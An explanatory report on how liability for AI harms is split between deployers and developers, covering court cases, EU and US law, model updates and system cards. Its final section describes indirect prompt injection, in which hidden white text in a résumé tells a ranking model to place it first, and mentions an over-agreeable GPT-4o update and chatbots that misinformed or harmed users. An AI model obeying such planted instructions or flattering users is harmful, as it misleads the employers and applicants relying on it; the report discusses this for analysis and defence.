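# How Deployer Liability Shapes What AI Developers Disclose About Model Safety

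## Developers, deployers and what each can see

Deployer liability is a legal arrangement in which the business that uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system (the deployer), rather than the company that trained its model (the developer), bears most of the cost when the system causes harm. Many employers, banks and public offices now use models that they did not build. Someone wrongly turned down for a job or a loan by such a system has usually dealt only with the deployer. The deployer may then be liable for harm from a model whose training, testing and later changes it could not observe. The effect on developers is disputed. Deployer liability might lead them to tell their business customers more or less about safety, and to spend more or less on it.

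### The chain from developer to applicant

The developer is the firm that trains a model and offers it to others. An integrator builds a product on that model and sells it to the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "recipient" for the person who is affected by the result but had no part in producing it.

Sources use these terms differently. EU law calls the developer a "provider", and the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, uses "downstream provider" in its list of legal definitions to mean a firm that integrates a model, whether its own or one it bought. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm in the middle, while *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the EU meaning of "deployer" as the person or body that uses a system under its own authority.

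One firm can fill two of these roles. OpenAI trains the GPT models and also sells ChatGPT, the system that runs on them. Microsoft's Copilot also runs on a GPT model, but the model and the system come from different companies. Schnurr (2026) observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that the seller of such a system may lack full information about the model inside it. Cloud companies add another link to the chain, since a customer that uses a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud company and perhaps none with the developer.

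Under the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI, a deployer can also become the provider of a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens if it rebrands the system, modifies it substantially or gives it a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A staffing firm that buys a tool sold for ranking job applicants is a deployer. If it instead uses a general chatbot to rank them, then on Schnurr's reading it has probably become the provider of a high-risk system. That does not make it the provider of the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm reaches that threshold when modifying the model takes more than one-third of the computing work that went into the original training, and most fine-tuning (further training, often on a customer's own data) takes less. American usage is looser. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle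 and Value Chain* (2024), from the federal telecommunications agency, counts any deployer that fine-tunes a model as a downstream developer.

Like the roles, knowledge is spread unevenly along the chain. Reed and colleagues write that developers know the limits and known failures of their models but not how customers will use them. The business at the end of the chain knows the use but may not know about failures that someone further up has already found. General-purpose models widen the gap. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that the maker of a résumé-screening program knows it will screen résumés, while the maker of a general-purpose model will find many eventual uses hard or impossible to foresee.

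Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, give three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the business that has to manage it. A supplier may withhold it for commercial confidentiality. The supplier may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' parts work together, so nobody can see it until the system is in use. A developer can disclose what it has kept secret, but not a flaw it never looked for, so its spending on safety tests matters as well as its openness about the results.

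### API access and open weights

What a deployer can examine depends mostly on how it gets the model. With API access, its software sends text to the model over the internet and receives text back. The staffing firm can use this access to submit the same résumé under different names and compare the scores, or to count how many applicants from each group the tool puts forward. But it cannot inspect the model's internals to find out why a résumé got a particular score.

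In most cases, a deployer does not get the model's output scores, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. These scores show the probability the model gave each possible next word or word fragment, and they help detect changes to the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent a one-letter prompt and compared the average scores for the first fragment of the reply. This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the model endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 API companies, returned the scores on request.

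A customer with an open-weight model holds the model itself, so it can run the model on its own machines, study the internals, train it further and keep one version unchanged indefinitely. All of this takes money and skill. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) count expertise, computing power and infrastructure among the resources that AI companies have and their opponents in court usually lack. A staffing firm is likely to lack them too.

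Even a skilled customer cannot learn everything about a model from its weights. The weights hold no readable record of the training data, and they do not come with the developer's internal test results or a list of known failures. Customers who have the weights depend on the developer for this information, just as API customers do. Cen and colleagues report that Meta, for example, released the weights of Llama 2 but withheld the mix of training data, citing competitive reasons.

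Deployers also may not know when a developer changes a model without announcing it. In April 2025 a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) notes that the model kept the same name throughout, so a firm that had tested it shortly before could not know whether its results still held.

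How common this is depends on what counts as a change. Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, at 7 of 10 companies. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models that these companies were serving, so open weights protect a customer against silent changes only if it runs its own copy. Two of the companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details; xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. The researchers flagged nothing at OpenAI, but a second study found frequent changes in a tag that OpenAI attached to its responses to identify the configuration behind them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 readings of this tag and found no stable value for any of six model names. The steadiest, a dated version that customers would expect to be fixed, had 37 different tags in two months.

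These findings are compatible. They come from different months, the tag can change without the answers changing, and Chauvin and colleagues deliberately flagged only large shifts. From outside, though, a deployer has trouble telling harmless maintenance from a change that matters. *API-TAIL* (2026), a method for catching companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model, has to allow for honest companies also altering their outputs through undocumented settings.

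### The legal burdens on a deployer

A deployer may have to pay for harm whose causes it could not see, and the test for liability depends on which body of law applies.

In negligence, the claimant must show that the business failed to take reasonable care. Reed and colleagues note that responsibility for a machine's failure depends on what was foreseeable and on the precautions taken against it, so it is not absolute. The deployer's liability therefore depends partly on what it knew or should have found out. A firm that ignored a warning about biased rankings is in a worse position than one that had no way to learn of the bias.

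Strict product liability depends on whether the product was defective, regardless of how much care was taken. It falls mainly on makers, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends it to the makers of defective components and software, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A deployer faces it mainly when it becomes a maker itself, for instance by selling its own product built on the model. The doctrine is also hard to apply to models that change after sale, because it assumes that the defect was there when the product left the manufacturer. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) discusses this problem.

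Discrimination law is the greatest worry for a staffing firm because some of it imposes liability for outcomes alone. Cen and colleagues explain that under the US Fair Housing Act, for example, claimants can rely on a policy's unequal outcomes without proving intent. Brown (2023) notes in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that Britain's Equality Act 2010 applies to AI hiring tools. A firm can break outcome-based rules by using a tool whose bias it neither wanted nor knew about.

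Regulators can impose penalties whether or not anyone sues. The AI Act classifies AI used in employment as high-risk, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Contract claims come from the deployer's own clients. An employer that paid a staffing firm for a shortlist may sue if it is worse than the firm promised. The firm's contracts with its suppliers also determine much of what it can recover from them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues statements on how English law treats new technology, takes contracts as the starting point for most AI disputes. A summary by the law firm Clyde & Co, *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), adds that a model developer may seek to exclude liability for a customer's particular deployment.

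### What counts as deployer liability

Deployer liability means that the deployer bears the cost once statutes, court rulings and contracts have all had their effect, so none of these rules establishes it alone. Suppose a court orders the staffing firm to pay $1,000,000. If the developer has promised to reimburse the whole sum, the developer bears the cost and there is no deployer liability. If the firm can recover only $50,000, there is deployer liability because the firm bears the remaining $950,000.

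Under shared fault, several parties each bear part of the loss according to what they contributed. The shares are hard to establish when one company supplies the data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* identifies this difficulty as a gap in joint and several liability, the rule that lets a claimant collect the full sum from any one of the responsible parties. Shared fault can become deployer liability in practice if the deployer's contribution is the only one anyone can prove.

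Liability can also fall on the end user. If a recruiter instructs the ranking tool to leave out older applicants, the law might make the recruiter pay instead of the deployer. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes reducing the developer's liability, and increasing that of the deployer or the user, when someone downstream removes the safeguards from a model accessed through an API.

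### Who receives safety information

A developer can give safety information to the public, to regulators or to its business customers. Schnurr matches these channels to the sensitivity of the information. General facts about what a model does can go on a website. The developer can share performance figures and test procedures with a customer under a confidentiality agreement. Details of security weaknesses may be suitable only for a regulator or a trusted third party.

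A disclosure that serves one reader may be nearly useless to another. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the reports that companies file with the US securities regulator, which must cover the risks that a reasonable investor would think important. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. This need not mean that companies are concealing risks, because the filings aren't meant to cover harms that cost shareholders nothing. The filings would not help the staffing firm much, since a general statement that AI may discriminate does not show whether a particular model ranks women below men with the same experience. Reports to regulators can be more specific but still not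 reach the firm. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

### The staffing firm and two hypotheses

Suppose the staffing firm ranks its applicants with a tool built on a developer's model and accessed through an API. For illustration, assume the firm is one of 100 similar customers, each with a 4% chance per year of losing $1,000,000 to a discrimination claim. The expected loss is 0.04 × $1,000,000 = $40,000 a year for each firm, and 100 × $40,000 = $4,000,000 a year for all of them.

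That comes to an average of four losses a year across the group but only one every 25 years for a single firm, so each firm will learn very little about the tool from its own experience. A developer that heard about every loss could see a pattern much sooner. If a flaw in the shared model causes the losses, many may also happen at once, which would make a bad year far worse without changing the average.

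There are two opposed hypotheses about what happens when the 100 customers bear these losses and the developer does not. Under the demand hypothesis, the customers' liability leads the developer to disclose more. A firm with $40,000 a year at stake has reason to ask what the developer knows, pay more for a model with better evidence behind it, or switch to a competitor, so a developer that wants to keep the contract has to answer. In *Responsibility for AI*, the record of a Singapore roundtable, Norhashim reports something similar in finance, where direct liability for failures and bias in their AI systems prompts banks to negotiate specific terms with developers.

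Under the indifference hypothesis, a developer that faces no liability has no reason to supply the information or to look for flaws. The reasoning comes from the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law, which holds that when several parties can each reduce a risk, a rule that shields one of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI. Customers may ask for the information and not get it. Norhashim also records the concern that developers can offer take-it-or-leave-it terms when customers have few distinct alternatives, and the law firm A&O Shearman's guide *AI and accountability* warns integrators that they may not obtain enough information from the model's provider to satisfy their own customers.

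In both hypotheses, the deployer wants the information. They differ on whether this gives the developer enough reason to provide it. The bank example does not settle that question for smaller buyers, because a developer would notice losing a large bank's business, whereas the staffing firm is one customer in a hundred.

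## When the deployer pays and when a claim reaches the developer

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A dispute over an airline ticket shows the simplest form of deployer liability. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced rate within 90 days. But the reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow such refunds after travel. After flying from Vancouver to Toronto and back, Moffatt applied for the refund, and Air Canada refused it.

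British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

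Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

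No developer or software supplier was before the tribunal, and Air Canada did not tell it what kind of chatbot this was. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide whether a supplier had sold a faulty product or the airline had set up a sound one badly. The answer would not have changed the result, because the airline owed the duty to its customer regardless of who built the software.

The decision does not bind any court, but its reasoning is conventional. TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents* quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier, who argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, just as it holds a company liable for the mistakes of writers it hires. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously,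 according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The rule applies to both developers and deployers but leaves open which of them should pay.

### Why claimants start with the deployer

An applicant rejected by the staffing firm probably does not know which company sold the ranking tool, and is even less likely to know which developer's model it uses. A claimant who sues the deployer can also rely on a duty that courts already recognise, because employment discrimination statutes place their duties on employers and employment agencies, and consumer contracts bind the business that made the sale.

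A claim against the developer needs more evidence, because the claimant has to show that the model had a flaw and that this flaw caused the harm, rather than the deployer's settings or the recruiter's instructions. The developer holds most of this evidence, as Cen and colleagues found for AI litigation in general. For a loss the size of Moffatt's, an expert witness alone would cost more than the award. And if the deployer is solvent and liable for the whole loss, the claimant gains little from adding a second defendant.

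Claimants have pursued the supplier mainly when it did something close to the deployer's own job or when the harm was severe. Two American lawsuits are examples.

### Mobley v. Workday: the vendor as the employer's agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. All of them turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, in federal court in California, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

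Workday replied that it was neither an employer nor an employment agency. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, since it did not find candidates for employers, but she let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The federal discrimination statutes cover agents as well as employers. According to the complaint, employers had handed Workday part of the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Lin distinguished this from a spreadsheet that an employer sets up to filter applicants, because the spreadsheet's seller takes no part in the decision.

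In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, open to applicants aged 40 and over whom the tools had allegedly screened out since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July she extended the collective to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. In both orders Lin decided who could join the case and did not rule on whether the tools discriminate. Workday denies that they do.

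The agency theory gives claimants an additional defendant without releasing the employer. The integrator that sells the staffing firm its ranking tool resembles Workday, because its product scores and sorts applicants. The developer of the general-purpose model inside that tool supplies text on request to thousands of products and has not agreed to perform anyone's hiring, so a court could well see it as closer to the spreadsheet's seller. On the reasoning so far, *Mobley* extends liability to the integrator more readily than to the developer.

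### Garcia v. Character Technologies: the supplier of a component

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a companion service run by Character Technologies. She sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Character Technologies was both developer and deployer because it had built the models as well as the service, and Google was the upstream defendant.

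In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the ruling as one of several in which courts have begun to apply product liability to AI systems.

The case against Google relied on an older rule about components. The maker of a part is liable if the part is defective. It can also be liable for a sound part if it substantially participated in building that part into the finished product, and the combination was defective. Character.AI's founders had developed a language model at Google before they left to start the company, and Garcia alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into Character.AI. Conway found these allegations sufficient for the claim to proceed. Google maintained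 that it had not created, designed or managed the app.

In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, along with families who had brought similar suits in other states, so no court will test the allegations in this case. Other claimants can cite the ruling on the complaint to support the theory, but no jury has applied it. The theory's second branch would also be hard to use against a developer that only sells API access, because such a developer usually takes no part in designing its customers' products.

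Character.AI's later bankruptcy shows why an upstream defendant can matter. Futurism reported in October 2026 that the company, once worth more than $1 billion, had declared bankruptcy. In December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company but does not ordinarily protect other defendants. People with injury claims usually become unsecured creditors, who get paid only after lenders with collateral, and the buyer usually takes the business free of old claims. A family with an unpaid claim therefore has more reason to pursue a solvent supplier such as Google, even if the legal theory is harder to prove.

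The standard of liability also limits claims against developers. Law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), that US courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI companies strictly liable, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and nobody has yet settled what reasonable care in those tasks requires.

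### How jurors divide the fault

Jurors in American negligence cases often have to divide fault by percentage. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when jurors want to assign some of the fault to the AI system, which is not a legal person and cannot pay. The researchers recruited 199 US participants online and gave each two of four written cases of unintended harm: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

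Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the AI system could bear no fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In a third round, participants learned how the percentages would translate into money under different legal rules.

In the first round, 36% of participants assigned the AI system some fault in at least one case. They did so in about 38% of answers on the two cases where the deployer had helped cause the harm, and in 10% to 16% of answers on the two where it had not. In 71 (73%) of the 97 usable answers that assigned the AI system some fault, the victim's or the user's share rose by more than a small allowance for rounding once the AI system was removed, so the deployer did not absorb all of the AI system's share.

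This is partly arithmetic, because removing one party raises the others' percentages. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also compared each answer with a simple rescaling of the first answer. By that stricter test, fault moved disproportionately to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

One participant's answers about the leaked manuscript show what this can cost. The participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Adding the AI system's share to the deployer's would have brought the deployer to 55%. The participant's second answer was 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. If the loss were $100,000, the victim's award fell by the victim's share of fault, and each defendant paid only its own share, the victim could recover $75,000 instead of $90,000, and the deployer would owe $30,000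 instead of $55,000.

The legal rules made little difference to how participants divided fault. Some US states bar a victim who is half or more at fault from recovering anything, and some make a defendant with most of the fault liable for the full award. Participants who learned of such a rule rarely moved their fault percentages across the threshold that triggered it. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly liable for the whole award with little risk that juries would adjust their findings to defeat the rule.

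Participants answered the survey individually, without lawyers or deliberation. The cases also had no separate developer, because the researchers assume that a developer and a deployer will divide the cost by contract. The experiment therefore cannot show whether jurors would shift fault from the deployer to the developer. It does suggest that victims and users bear some of the cost a deployer might expect to bear, which would also give the deployer less reason to question the developer. Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions assigns developers and deployers responsibility in proportion to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases.

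### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has given some claimants a much more direct route to the developer. Its revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs products placed on the market before then. Both impose strict product liability, but lawyers long disagreed about whether the 1985 directive covered software. The new directive expressly covers software, whether installed or accessed over the internet, and its preamble treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that its developer supplied outside any commercial activity.

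The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made that product defective. A component can be intangible, including a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, so a model that an integrator accesses through an API plausibly counts. The injured person can claim the full amount from either company. The component's maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. A developer could use this defence against an integrator that disabled the model's safeguards.

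Under the directive, a manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, that was within its control. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product becomes a manufacturer itself. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that the test for this should match the AI Act's test for becoming a model's new provider. They would combine a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change introduced or increased a risk. A deployer whose fine-tuning used little computing power could therefore still become a manufacturer under their approach.

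Two procedural rules address the gap between what the claimant and the defendant know about the product. A claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

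A further presumption helps claimants when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the harm. The claimant then need only show that the defect or the link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence, which is easier for a developer that tested its model and kept the results than for one that did not test. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to test, but also a reason to worry about what the tests will reveal.

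Neither the manufacturer nor its suppliers can use a contract to exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. The ban does not cover contracts between businesses, so an integrator's contract with the developer may limit how much the integrator can recover after compensating a consumer. The directive also expressly lets a small software company agree with its customers that it will not have to reimburse them.

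The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner did not use professionally. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. The preamble adds that discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not by themselves create liability under the directive. An applicant rejected by the staffing firm therefore could not use it unless the rejection led to something like diagnosed depression. The firm could not use it to recover what it had paid the applicant either.

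A directive takes effect between private parties only through national law, and each member state has until 9 December 2026 to pass that law. If a country misses that deadline, a claimant there cannot enforce the directive directly against a company, but courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The EU had planned a second law for claims based on fault. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. It would have helped with some claims that product liability leaves out, including discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Those claims remain under national law, where the deployer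 is usually still the easiest defendant to sue.

### US proposals to move liability upstream

The United States has no comparable federal statute. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks want to hold developers financially responsible under existing liability law instead of new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent causes damage or how careful a developer has to be. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) argues for changes to the law, and members of Congress have proposed several.

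The most detailed bill is the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), which Richard Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025. Claimants could sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise or an unreasonably dangerous defect. The developer would be strictly liable on the last ground, even if the claimant had no contract with it.

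A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it caused the harm by intentionally misusing the system contrary to its intended use. A use that the developer intends cannot count as either. If the developer names no intended use, the court infers one from the market it targeted and how it distributed the product. Developers would therefore benefit from describing intended uses narrowly, since a deployer that knowingly went beyond them could share the liability.

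Under the bill, if the developer is in the case and can pay, the court must dismiss a deployer that neither modified nor misused the system. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer takes its place, though it may then seek reimbursement from the developer. Contract terms that unreasonably limit the developer's liability under the bill would be unenforceable, including terms in its contracts with deployers.

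Suppose the bill applied to the $1,000,000 claim against the staffing firm, the applicant could prove a defect, and the firm had used the tool as intended. The firm would pay nothing under the bill if a solvent developer were in the case, but if the developer were bankrupt, the firm could owe the entire $1,000,000 and its right to reimbursement would be worth little. The firm would therefore have reason to find out about the developer's finances as well as its safety tests. The dismissal rule covers only lawsuits under the bill, so an applicant could still sue the firm under the discrimination statutes.

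By mid-2026 the bill had not moved beyond its referral to the Judiciary Committee, according to the *AI LEAD Act* page on the bill tracker wtfvote.us, although another tracker, PolicyRisk, shows new cosponsors in March. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft rather than a formal bill, to clarify when developers are liable for harm from their AI agents. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that it would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

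Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have proposed a narrower measure on hacking by AI agents. According to Stanciuc, it would make developers liable if they fail to reasonably limit their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that it would also cover the agents' operators, with criminal as well as civil liability.

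**The Senate duty-of-care draft.** Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and it would override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that the negotiators had published no text. A duty limited to catastrophes would not help the staffing firm. Depending on its wording, the override could also remove state rules that now help deployers.

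The main argument for such laws is that developers can do the most to reduce the risk. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk and has drafted a strict liability bill for catastrophic harm, argues that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can hardly test or fix the underlying model. It also argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence about design, training and safety decisions. Even under strict liability, claimants would still have to show what caused the harm.

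A post from the Institute for Law & AI argues on economic grounds that if a developer pays for all the harm it causes, it has reason to spend on precautions until another dollar spent would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Under negligence, it only has to meet the standard of care that courts apply, which may be too low. The post emphasizes harm to third parties because people with no contract or market relationship with the company can't take their business elsewhere. The staffing firm's applicants are in that position.

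The AI LEAD Act's sponsors also say that liability leaves companies free to decide how to make their products safe. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary stresses that the bill prescribes no particular steps.

Opponents doubt that courts are ready. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that norms around AI are still forming, and that judges without technical expertise could shape its development in unintended ways. National Law Review objects that the AI LEAD Act would apply to harm that occurred before its enactment, so a company could be liable under a standard that did not exist when it acted.

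Another difficulty is that much of the risk comes from how a model is used. The same model can write a birthday poem or advise someone in a mental health crisis, and only the deployer decides which. Hacker and Holweg regard a customised model's output as the joint product of the developer and the customiser. They think the developer should generally not be liable for risks that come solely from the customer's use, unless, for example, it failed to warn about known limitations.

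This is a strong objection to making the developer pay for everything, but a weaker one to the AI LEAD Act. Under that bill, the claimant must prove a defect or a failing by the developer, and deployers are liable for their own modifications and deliberate misuse. Neither of these grounds for deployer liability obviously covers a deployer that uses a sound tool as intended but carelessly, for instance by letting it reject applicants with no human review.

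None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reported after the November elections that many more were coming.

### Where the deployer pays today

Whether the deployer pays depends more on the kind of harm than on the kind of AI system. The table shows which companies a claimant can most easily hold liable, before any contract shifts the cost between them.

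| Harm | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information that costs a customer money | Deployer | Deployer, under national law |
| Discrimination in hiring | Employer or staffing firm; perhaps also the vendor of the screening tool | Employer or staffing firm, under national equality law |
| Death or injury of a consumer | Deployer or developer, usually on proof of negligence or a defect | Maker of the system and maker of a defective model, without proof of fault, for products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
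| Hacking or other damage by an AI agent | Unsettled | Fault-based national law for businesses; the directive for consumers' own property and data |

The deployer generally pays when an AI system causes financial loss or discrimination in the EU or the United States. For injuries to consumers, this is ceasing to be true in the EU and is an open question in the United States, where companies have so far tended to settle such claims before trial. Canada has one small-claims decision on whether the deployer pays, and it concerned a financial loss.

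The rule holds for the staffing firm. Its expected losses of $40,000 a year come from discrimination claims. The EU directive doesn't cover those claims, and the agency theory in *Mobley* would extend them at most to the firm's software vendor. Under current law, then, the developer of the underlying model faces little risk of liability to the firm's applicants. A developer whose model also runs a companion app or a medical device faces more risk, and any test results or documentation it produces because of that risk may also reach the staffing firm.

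## What a deployer needs to know and what model cards and system cards tell it

To take reasonable care, the staffing firm needs six kinds of information about its ranking tool, and it can produce only some of them itself.

### The information needs of a careful deployer

The firm needs the tool's error rates on its own task, ranking résumés, separately for each group of applicants, because an average can hide a large gap between groups. If the tool errs on 4% of applicants in a group that makes up 80% of the total, and on 9% of the remaining 20%, the overall rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 9% = 5%.

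Recruiters also need to know how the tool tends to fail. For instance, it might misread two-column résumés or treat parental leave as unemployment. Recruiters can check for failures like these once someone has described them.

The firm needs to know which safeguards operate on the version it buys, because a developer can add filters and standing instructions to its own app that API customers do not get. It also needs dated notice of changes, and it needs to know what the developer assumes customers will do to use the model safely, such as having a person review every rejection.

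Finally, it needs reports of incidents at other customers, because its own losses are too rare to teach it much.

Having this information would not be a defence under discrimination rules based only on outcomes, but it would still help the firm avoid discriminatory outcomes.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted every released model to come with a short document on its intended uses, data, test results and limitations. Above all, they wanted developers to break results down by group and by combinations of groups, such as older women. One of their two sample cards listed error rates by age and gender for a program that detects smiles in photographs.

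A card like that would suit the staffing firm well if its tool were a model trained only to score résumés, but a general-purpose model has no single task on which its developer could report an error rate.

A system card covers more than a model card, describing the model together with the safeguards and product around it. Meta used the name in February 2022 for an account of how Instagram ranks posts. OpenAI used it that April for its image generator DALL·E 2, and in March 2023 for GPT-4. Since then, system cards have become the main safety documents for the most advanced models, and much of their content concerns dangers to the public rather than performance in a customer's business.

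### The GPT-6 Astra card

Suppose the integrator built the ranking tool on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and followed with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The table compares what the firm needs to know with the information in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| What the firm needs | Answered? | What the card offers |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on its task, by group | No | Rates of safe replies to deliberately difficult prompts |
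| Known failures | Partly | Tests of deception, manipulation and hidden instructions |
| Safeguards on the version it buys | Partly | A general account of safeguards, which the main safety scores exclude |
| Notice of changes | Partly | A dated log that customers have to check themselves |
| Conditions of safe use | Hardly | Cautions about how to read the scores |
| Incidents at other customers | Hardly | References to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models |

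OpenAI built its main safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The tests also measure whether replies were safe, not whether rankings were accurate. The OpenAI card has chapters on model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability, but its table of contents has no heading on hiring or on differences between demographic groups. Alignment and monitorability together fill about 50 pages, while hallucinations get about one. Because the card has a chapter on health, a hospital would learn more from it than the staffing firm would.

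The card is more useful on hidden instructions. An applicant can put a line of white text in a résumé telling the model to rank it first, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. OpenAI reports that its models resist 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. At those rates, about 2 of 1,000 attempts would succeed, compared with about 38 before. However, the test attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models to resist such attacks, and applicants may use tricks that GPT-Red did not generate.

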